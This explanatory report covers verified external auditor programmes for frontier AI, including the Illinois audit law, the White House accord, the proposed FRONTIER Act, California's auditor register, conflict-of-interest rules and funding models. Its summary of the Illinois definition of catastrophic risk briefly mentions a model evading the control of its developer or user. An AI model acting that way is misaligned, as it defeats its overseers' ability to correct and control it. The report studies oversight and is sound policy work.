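# Verified external auditor programmes for AI systems and the scope of audit credentials

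## What an external AI audit is, and who now requires or promises one

In an external audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, an independent outside body checks claims about the system, or about the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. A verified external auditor programme is a standing arrangement that makes such audits possible. It admits outside organisations after someone else has checked their identity, competence and independence, gives them more access than the public has, and sets the terms on which they report. Company accounts have long been audited in a similar way, but the practice is new for the most capable AI models. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require developers of these models to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028.

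### Audit, evaluation, red-teaming and certification

People use these four words almost interchangeably, so an invented example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a hospital group puts an assistant on its website that answers questions about symptoms and books appointments. Another company, the developer, trained the underlying model. The hospital group is the deployer, because it puts the model to use and adds its own instructions, its patient leaflets and a link to the booking system.

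An evaluation tests what the system does or can do. A tester might send the assistant 500 made-up messages, 100 of them describing a heart attack, and count how often it tells the patient to call an ambulance. The result is a figure for one version of the assistant on one set of messages.

Red-teaming is testing a system by acting as an attacker. The red-teamer tries to find any failure and cares less about how common it is. For example, they might spend an afternoon trying to talk the assistant into reading out another patient's appointments. Succeeding once proves that the weakness exists, but failing all afternoon is little evidence that it doesn't.

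An audit starts from a claim. Suppose the hospital group tells its insurer that the assistant passes every suspected emergency to a nurse, and that no change goes live until the clinical safety team has approved it. Test messages can provide evidence about the first part, but they can't settle the second, which depends on what staff did and recorded. An auditor would pick a handful of past updates, ask for the record of each approval, interview the staff who signed, confirm that the version under test is the version patients reach, and then report whether the evidence supports the claim. Evaluations and red-team results serve as evidence in an audit, but neither is an audit by itself.

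Certification is a formal statement, usually valid for a fixed period, that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard. An audit often comes before a certificate, but many audits end in a mixed finding and no certificate. A certificate also applies only to the subject it covers, so a patient could not learn from the hospital's information security certificate whether the assistant recognises a heart attack.

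The insurer in this story is a relying party, meaning someone who acts on an audit's conclusion. Regulators, customers and members of the public can also be relying parties. The organisation under audit is the auditee, which here could be either the developer or the hospital. An auditor with access only to the developer will not see the hospital's leaflets and instructions. If only the hospital gives access, the auditor will probably see nothing of how the developer trained the model.

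An auditor can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to alternative answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activations (the values the model computes while it works on an answer). The auditor needs separate permission for access to documents or staff.

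Auditors get this access through an audit credential and an audit endpoint. The credential is digital proof, such as a signed token, that identifies the auditor to a system and carries the auditor's permissions. Each permission, called a scope, states what the auditor may do to which resource and within what limits. The endpoint is the network address where the auditor uses the credential to access a system or its records, with settings that ordinary users do not get. Patients reach the assistant through the production endpoint, while the auditor might use an audit endpoint with fuller logs or with a filter switched off.

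This report uses "audit endpoint" as a descriptive phrase that follows no published standard. It is unconfirmed whether any standards body has defined the term, and the audit clause of the Illinois act does not contain it, so a contract that relies on the phrase needs to define it.

### Why a company's own disclosures do not settle the matter

Developers already publish a good deal about their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that publishing more would not be enough. It argues that many of the details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that readers need expert knowledge to interpret them. For example, a full account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, and a table of test scores means little to someone who cannot tell whether the test was hard.

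A company's public information can also be incomplete. Brundage and colleagues observe that it rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or shows whether the results carry over to other settings or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. An outsider can detect such omissions only if somebody compares the published document with the records behind it.

Outside scrutiny under private contract goes only part of the way. Most third-party assessments still use public information and public products, according to the same paper, and where developers do open up more, they usually do it through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence the timing of the work, its scope and what comes out at the end. That is a reason for a programme with rules fixed in advance. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or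 certify, METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions among them, and so have some interest in the demand for audits. The argument about omissions stands without them.)

The paper defines frontier AI auditing as outsiders verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information" and cover the whole organisation, including models the company uses only internally. Because audits differ in how much they can establish, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. By AAL-4, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and calls for the leading companies to reach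 AAL-2 soon, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on company statements. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

Disclosure still matters because an auditor needs a definite claim to check. Under the Illinois act, for example, the developer must publish a document, and the auditor must determine whether the developer followed it.

### Binding: the Illinois act

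Illinois followed California and New York in placing transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers but, unlike them, also requires an annual independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with no House amendment. The clauses below come from the Senate's engrossed text, which should therefore match the law.

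The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places the audit duty on a "large frontier developer". A company meets this definition if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The hospital group would not be covered, nor would any other business that only builds a product on someone else's model.

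The auditor checks whether the developer complies with section 10 of the act. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes, among other things, how the developer sets danger thresholds, secures unreleased weights, uses third parties to assess risk and handles the risks of using models internally. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

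A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover an assistant that misses heart attacks one patient at a time.

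Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as part of a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, and compares it with the audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act. That is fair, but the auditor measures the developer against a framework the developer wrote. If a company wrote an undemanding framework that touched every topic on the list, and followed it, an auditor could properly report substantial compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which leaves some room for criticism, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

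The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, and the audit is annual from then on. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have a short record to examine. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public report could appear well into 2028 or later.

**Competence and independence.** The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The developer chooses the auditor. The act does not create a list of approved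 firms like the one California's auditor registry is meant to provide.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the act. The developer may impose security protocols, such as limits on taking notes or copies, review on its own premises, and confidentiality terms. "Materials" plainly covers documents, but the Illinois General Assembly did not specify whether it covers querying a model, let alone inspecting its weights, so a developer and an auditor could interpret the term differently.

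The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, recommend improvements, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also list the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the method and the information reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

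**Publication and retention.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

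If the two state offices ask for the report, the developer must give them access "with redactions". A later clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to have some full reports, but the act does not say how the state would get them.

**Penalties.** A developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if it fails to commission the audit, publish a compliant document or report an incident as required, breaks its own framework, or makes a false statement the act forbids. For any company in scope, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the act creates no private right of action, so an insurer that relied on a bad report would have to sue under another law. The penalty clause does not cover careless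 auditors.

Under the act, the state agency may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent. A developer that declares it will comply with the designated one counts as compliant in Illinois to the extent that it does. To qualify, a federal law, regulation or guidance document must require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, and none does so yet.

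### Voluntary: the White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* also calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider checks the monitoring again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems in them.

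Under the third layer, each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces this wording.

Because of the word "or", a company could claim to have kept its promise by having an outside evaluator run a set of tests, without any audit in the sense above. The company is also measured against its own intentions, much as it is measured against its own framework in Illinois. Under the accord, the outsider's reports go to the company's board committee, whereas the Illinois act makes a redacted version public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single method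 of testing; the companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

Nothing in the accord is enforceable. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

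Two of the six had already promised something more specific. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps, the first of which was to embed third-party evaluators. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Anthropic committed to that step unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, as the news agency ANI reported that month. These pledges are voluntary too. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors give some idea of the access such a pledge can bring, and the European Union's rules also bear on access.

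Embedding an assessor among the auditee's staff directly addresses the problem of omissions, because the assessor can ask to see tests that were left out of the published report. Embedding alone is not an audit, because someone still has to state the criteria and report a conclusion to people outside the organisation. An assessor who shares an office with the auditee for months may also find it harder to stay independent.

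### Proposed: the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would go further than anything now in force. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and its sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers, both measured over the preceding 36 months. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. It would need an annual independent audit of compliance with its own framework, starting within a year of enactment. The terms for auditors' competence and financial interests closely follow those of the Illinois act. Because its revenue floor is much lower, the bill could cover a heavily funded laboratory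 with few sales that the Illinois act would not.

The upper tier is for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Each would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, for "ongoing assessment" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). This verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as mitigating catastrophic risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. That is far harder to judge than whether a company followed its own document, and two competent verifiers might well disagree about it.

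Under the bill before the US House of Representatives, a verification organisation could lose its licence if models it verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation. It could avoid revocation on this ground by showing that it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer did not carry out.

As of December 2026, all of this is still a proposal, and its terms are still changing. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November; Trahan's office said then that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Democrats won the House in the November elections, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone of New Jersey to take over the committee in January.

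*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. Her version would override only state laws less stringent than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so either version would probably have to be reintroduced in 2027, a year before the first Illinois audits are due.

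## Admitting auditors: competence, identity, independence and pay

The Illinois act requires a competent and independent auditor but leaves the developer to decide who that is. An auditor programme takes some of that decision away from the developer. The programme's operator has to register the audit organisation, test its competence, look for conflicts of interest, check the people it sends and review their work.

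On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills that partly address the admission of auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate an auditor with demonstrated expertise as an "independent verification organization". Neither obliges a company to hire an auditor, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes that bill as a voluntary framework. Both bills changed considerably in the legislature, and summaries of old drafts still circulate. For example, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final act under a summary of a safety commission that the act does not create.

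### Registering the organisation

From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of that compliance would probably count even if the developer volunteered for it, but a capability test unrelated to any legal duty probably would not.

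The applicant gives California's Government Operations Agency its business name and contact details, the state laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a self-description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to any standards the applicant applies and describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, though the applicant may redact trade secrets. The agency then issues a registration number, which the auditor must display on its advertising, and publishes the information next to a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

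The act does not require the agency to test what the applicant has written. It requires no examination, minimum experience or inspection before registration, and it gives the agency no express power to turn down an applicant whose methods look weak. The agency may write regulations and adopt further professional standards, so it could add such checks before 2029. As the act stands, registration shows a relying party only that the auditor has filed its paperwork and is subject to the act's rules of conduct.

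The published procedure could still be useful, because a rival or a journalist can compare it with what the auditor does. An earlier draft, which CalMatters keeps in marked-up form, would have made it more useful. That draft required enough detail for a third party to judge whether the audits followed industry standards, and documents substantiating any claims of accuracy.

Other states are trying more selective admission. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state can select up to five verifiers, and an Ohio bill under which the attorney general would license them. With only five to choose, officials have time to examine each one properly. But a company unhappy with all five has no alternative, and one bad choice would make up a fifth of the approved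 verifiers.

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, a national regulator vets researchers for one project at a time. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that they can keep the data secure, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. They must also show that the access they want is necessary and proportionate. The platform can propose different data, and the regulator decides. The regulator can end access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

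Vetting each project separately ties access to a specific question, which a general register cannot do. But the conditions suit universities and would exclude most commercial audit firms. A programme for AI audits could adopt part of this approach by checking the organisation once and approving each engagement separately.

### Testing competence

SB 813 should supply the test that the register lacks. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements and the criteria for designation. (This deadline binds only the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues take it as the date by which verifiers must be designated.) Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of a system in operation and whether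 they employ people with enough technical expertise. It has not yet decided how much expertise is enough, and the first Illinois audits may begin before it designates anyone.

Certificates are the easiest evidence of competence to obtain, but they can cover much less than readers assume. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. A firm accredited under this standard should be able to check whether the hospital group has a procedure for approving updates to its assistant, and whether staff follow it. Accreditation is little evidence that the firm can measure whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

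Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors. A foundational tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements would cover specialties such as capability evaluation, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations would earn accreditation through their credentialed staff and quality management systems. People without accreditation could still do limited work on an audit, such as technical analysis, which would give newcomers a way into the field.

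Such courses and credentials show what a person has studied. To test whether that person can do the job, Kalkar and colleagues draw on the example of forensic laboratories, where technicians analyse samples whose true content the examiner already knows. Where possible, the examiner mixes these samples into routine work so that the technicians don't take special care over them.

In an AI version, the programme might take a copy of the hospital's assistant and plant a fault in it, so that it stops escalating chest pain when the patient writes in Spanish. It would give the copy to several candidate firms, with the same access and the same week to work in, and count how many find the fault. It would also leave some copies without a planted fault, to catch firms that report a problem every time. The test costs money and someone has to keep inventing faults, but it measures performance directly.

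A firm that passes the admission checks may still use a method that cannot support its conclusion. Forensic scientists have had to learn to assess competence and methods separately, and Kalkar and colleagues want separate institutions to validate the methods used in AI evaluation. They also want verifiers to say when no reliable method exists for a question. It is sensible for a programme to require this now, because neither the validating institutions nor an accepted set of methods exists yet.

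Competence also depends on the subject. An excellent red-teamer may not know that an aching jaw can be a sign of a heart attack, so an audit of the hospital's assistant needs a clinician on the team. Kalkar and colleagues would designate verifiers for defined categories of work, so that a firm approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not use that approval to assess cyber capabilities. Few firms will cover every subject. Kalkar and colleagues, like Brundage and colleagues, would allow consortia and subcontractors, provided that one lead organisation answers for the whole audit.

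### Conflicts of interest

California's register bars an auditor from taking on a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a relationship. An auditor also may not evaluate its own work, so a firm that wrote the hospital group's emergency procedure could not later audit it. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules are treated as meeting the act's independence rules.

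The act does not explicitly ban auditors from selling the auditee other services at the same time. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid verifiers from selling advice or remediation to companies they evaluate, because a consulting contract can be worth much more than the audit.

SB 813 and the Illinois act both forbid fees that depend on the result. This prevents the crudest form of bribery, but an auditor on a flat fee can still be anxious to please the developer. Suppose a testing firm earns $8 million a year, $3 million of it from one developer. The fee is the same whatever the report says, but the contract ends in December, the developer can hire anyone it likes for next year, and the firm is about to report that the developer's safeguards don't work. Even if nobody makes a threat, the firm's managers know the report could lose them $3 million a year.

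A developer can withhold access as well as payment, and Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may believe continued access depends on favourable findings. This applies even to an evaluator that charges nothing. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has been funded by donations. Up to 2025, its stated practice was to decline payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it did accept free model access and computing credits. Declining payment removes the concern about fees, but an evaluator in METR's position still needs the developer to grant access next time, and its reputation depends on having tested the newest models.

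**Limits on revenue from one client.** In other fields, regulators and professional bodies typically treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. The testing firm in the example gets 37.5 per cent from its largest client. Its revenue would have to grow to $20 million to bring that client's share down to 15 per cent, and to $30 million to bring it down to 10 per cent.

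A specialist firm may be unable to meet these limits. If it audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees and did nothing else, each would account for nearly 17 per cent of its revenue. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of client. A large consultancy would easily meet any such limit. Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture on embedded evaluation in September 2026, and no single AI developer is likely to provide a tenth of Accenture's revenue. But consultancies also make money by helping clients adopt AI, and a revenue limit doesn't address that interest.

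California came close to a stricter rule. A draft of SB 813 defined a verification organisation as one without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the party it assesses. The final version, as reproduced by CalMatters, drops the word "financial" from the independence criterion and instead requires the agency to consider whether the verifier manages its conflicts well enough that financial relationships do not affect its judgement. A verifier with a single client could therefore still argue that it qualifies.

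**Equity.** Many of the people who know most about frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues say that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the auditee and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Kalkar and colleagues would recuse anyone who holds direct equity in the auditee or whose immediate family does.

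The stricter rule is easier to defend to outsiders but makes auditors harder to recruit. Former employees cannot always sell their shares, because several leading developers are private companies and they may have to wait for a buyer. Someone with an ordinary pension may also own a tiny stake in a developer, or in its largest investor, through index funds. A programme could reasonably ignore such stakes and concentrate on holdings large enough to matter to the person who has them.

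AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, rules out pay that depends on the result. It also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence, and covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication. Readers can then discount a report from a firm that depends financially on its client. Disclosure doesn't remove that dependence, so it works better alongside a limit on dependence than in place of one.

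### Checking the people

Admission so far has concerned firms, but individuals read the files and query the model. A programme therefore needs the name of everyone who will have access. It should check each person's identity document, confirm with the firm that they work there and are assigned to this engagement, and collect a signed declaration of interests. For sensitive material, it may also need to security-screen them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designating body, or a contractor it trusts, run physical and cyber-security checks on verifiers and their staff.

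California's register does none of this. It records the audit firm, which must itself apply the rules about individuals. Two of those rules concern movement between auditor and auditee. The firm may not assign someone to an audit if the auditee employed them during the previous 12 months in a job with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit.

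So an engineer who built the hospital assistant's emergency filter and left in March could not audit that filter until the following March, while a former colleague from the billing department could start at once. The lead auditor could accept a job at the hospital the day after finishing. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for an auditee for 12 months after the audit. This was the more important half of the rule, because an auditor who hopes to work for the auditee has a reason to please it, and frontier developers pay very well.

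Longer cooling-off periods exclude more people with relevant expertise. If a long period would exclude too many, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who is not a recent employee. The lead might be in charge in name only, while the subcontractor does the real work. Requiring the lead to sign the findings makes this riskier for the lead, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results.

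The final act also has no general duty of confidentiality. An earlier draft allowed an auditor to disclose an auditee's confidential information only with written permission or in listed cases, such as a court order or a regulator's inquiry. Without that clause, confidentiality depends on the contract, trade secret law and, for accountants, their professional code. Developers that want protection will write their own terms, which could easily restrict disclosure more than the draft did. A programme would do better to write one standard clause that protects real secrets and names the authorities an auditor may always speak to.

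The act gives whistleblowers at audit firms some protection. A firm may not stop an employee from telling the attorney general, the labour commissioner or the registry that the firm is breaking the act, or punish the employee for doing so. This covers only misconduct by the audit firm, so an employee whose firm has behaved properly but who discovers something alarming at the auditee would have to look for protection in other laws.

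### Review and removal

Under AB 1405, an auditor can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general or another enforcement authority for any violation of the act. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The act itself sets no fine. If the auditor is an accountant in good standing, the agency passes the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

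The process depends on complaints. Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate, but nothing requires it to inspect auditors who have attracted no complaint. The auditee and the auditor's own staff are best placed to complain, but an auditee with a lenient auditor has an incentive not to.

SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending and terminating designated verifiers that take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, departures from appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's integrity or competence. Each verifier must also report annually on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. This is a better list than the register's, although the agency has not yet written the procedures.

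Routine inspection would catch more. Kalkar and colleagues want the designating body to examine a mix of audits, some chosen at random, some high-stakes and some that have drawn credible complaints. The body would accept each audit, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. A verifier whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and it could not take on new work after serious or repeated failures. California's registered auditors must keep their supporting documents for at least ten years, so those records would be available to inspectors.

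Brundage and colleagues would give this job to an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It would be a private non-profit, so it could pay more than a government department. Its standards would need government approval. It could revoke accreditation, levy fines and refer serious cases for enforcement. To make capture harder, several governments could appoint and remove its board members, and a significant share of the board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

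One inspection method they suggest is having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If two competent teams disagree about the same evidence, the overseer learns something useful about the teams or the method. Repeating an audit roughly doubles its cost, so an overseer would have to choose which audits to repeat.

### Who pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that was refused the top grade by one agency could try another. Ratings became less accurate measures of risk, and investors who relied on them lost money when the housing market collapsed. Kalkar and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI evaluation, where the developer usually decides whether an evaluation happens and who does it. Several alternatives exist, which differ in who chooses the auditor and who pays.

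| Source of the money | Who chooses the auditor | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee, under contract | Auditee | Credit ratings before 2008 | The auditor wants the next contract |
| Auditee, on a regulator's order | Regulator or auditee | "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | Needs a regulator with the power and knowledge to use it |
| Voluntary pool | The pool's managers | The International Accord on garment factory safety | Companies can leave or stop paying |
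| Compulsory levy | The fund's administrator | Fees that fund American drug reviews | Needs a law and a new institution |
| Insurer | Insurer | Inspections of insured property | Covers only the risks in the policy |
| State | State | Government safety inspections | Budget cuts, pay limits and political pressure |

An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a good reason to want an honest report. This incentive could work well for the hospital group, whose likely accidents are the sort insurers can price, but it would work less well for a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with operational risks from deploying and using AI, and much less with the deep uncertainties of developing frontier models.

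State funding completely removes auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit. But hiring is difficult, because the people needed could earn several times a civil servant's salary at those companies.

Kalkar and colleagues favour a compulsory pool. Companies would pay fees on a sliding scale into a fund. Its administrator would sit inside the body that designates verifiers, but would have its own governance and take no part in designation. Verifiers would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation. The administrator would first discard plans that are technically inadequate or insecure, compare costs among the rest, and use rotation or competition where several firms qualify. A company could object to its verifier because of a documented conflict or a gap in qualifications, but it could not choose one. The fund would pay at set milestones, whatever the findings, and would hold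 a reserve for repeating evaluations. (All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in seeing more money flow to evaluators.)

The precedents for this scheme are weaker than they look. American drug companies pay fees that fund a government agency's own reviewers, and American listed companies pay a levy that funds the PCAOB but still hire and pay their own auditors. These cases show that the law can make an industry pay for scrutiny, but not what happens when someone else assigns a private auditor to a company that would rather have picked its own.

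### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested that question on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain polluting plants to commission a yearly audit from a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years.

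Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then returned to a random sample of the plants and measured the pollution again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians' readings.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

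Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. Because these firms had the same skills under both systems, the false reports came from their incentives, and better training would not have fixed them.

This is strong evidence that letting firms choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt audits, and that a programme can reduce the problem. It is less certain how far this applies to AI. The researchers changed several things at once, so the separate effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements are unknown. A second technician can also check a chimney reading within days, whereas much of an AI audit consists of judgements, such as whether a safeguard is adequate, on which two honest auditors may differ.

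Random assignment makes sense with hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and perhaps two or three firms able to test for a particular danger, so assigning them at random would amount to taking turns. The experiment is probably more useful as a model for auditing deployers. A health regulator with 300 hospitals using similar AI assistants could copy it almost step by step, including the repeat visits.

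In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of the year towards payment models that don't leave auditors financially dependent on the organisations they audit. There has been little legislative progress. SB 813 expressly allows a verifier to take payment at market rates from the company it assesses.

### A small pool, and the critics outside it

All of these checks shrink the supply of auditors, which is already small. Nobody seems to have a good count of auditors, and Brundage and colleagues ask funders to pay for regular measurements of audit capacity. The existing pool also overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by the Center for Democracy & Technology that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, who often share professional networks and ways of thinking about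 risk.

Strict admission rules can leave few eligible auditors. If a programme requires years of experience with frontier models, most people who qualify will have gained it at a frontier developer. If it also requires that they left long ago and hold no shares in the developer, hardly anyone may pass. Fees could be another barrier. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an early draft of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a university laboratory or a small charity could not afford. The final act caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the system but does not require them to recover all of it, so the agency can charge less.

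Critics may be at the greatest disadvantage. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that model access, legal protection and institutional standing are unevenly distributed, and that all three affect who can carry out assessments that matter. Researchers from the Global South are consistently underrepresented. People who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

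A neutrality rule could exclude competent critics who have no financial stake. California requires auditors to exercise "independent, objective, and impartial professional judgment", and a developer might argue that someone who has called its products dangerous cannot do so. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators with no preferred outcome, but accept that neutrality doesn't mean having no views, and that political and ideological conflicts are hard to identify. Until there is a reliable way to identify them, a programme should not treat published criticism as a conflict. It could instead ask auditors for a record tracing each finding back to the evidence, which would expose bias either for or against the developer.

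The objection is good against a single strict gate for everybody, but weaker against strict rules for the few people who will see model weights or lead an audit, since their mistakes can do serious damage. Others on the team can do limited work under supervision, and Brundage and colleagues see academics, including graduate students, as a large source of people who already have many of the skills. Where a programme waives a rule because it can't find anyone else, it should disclose this in the report so that relying parties can judge the exception.

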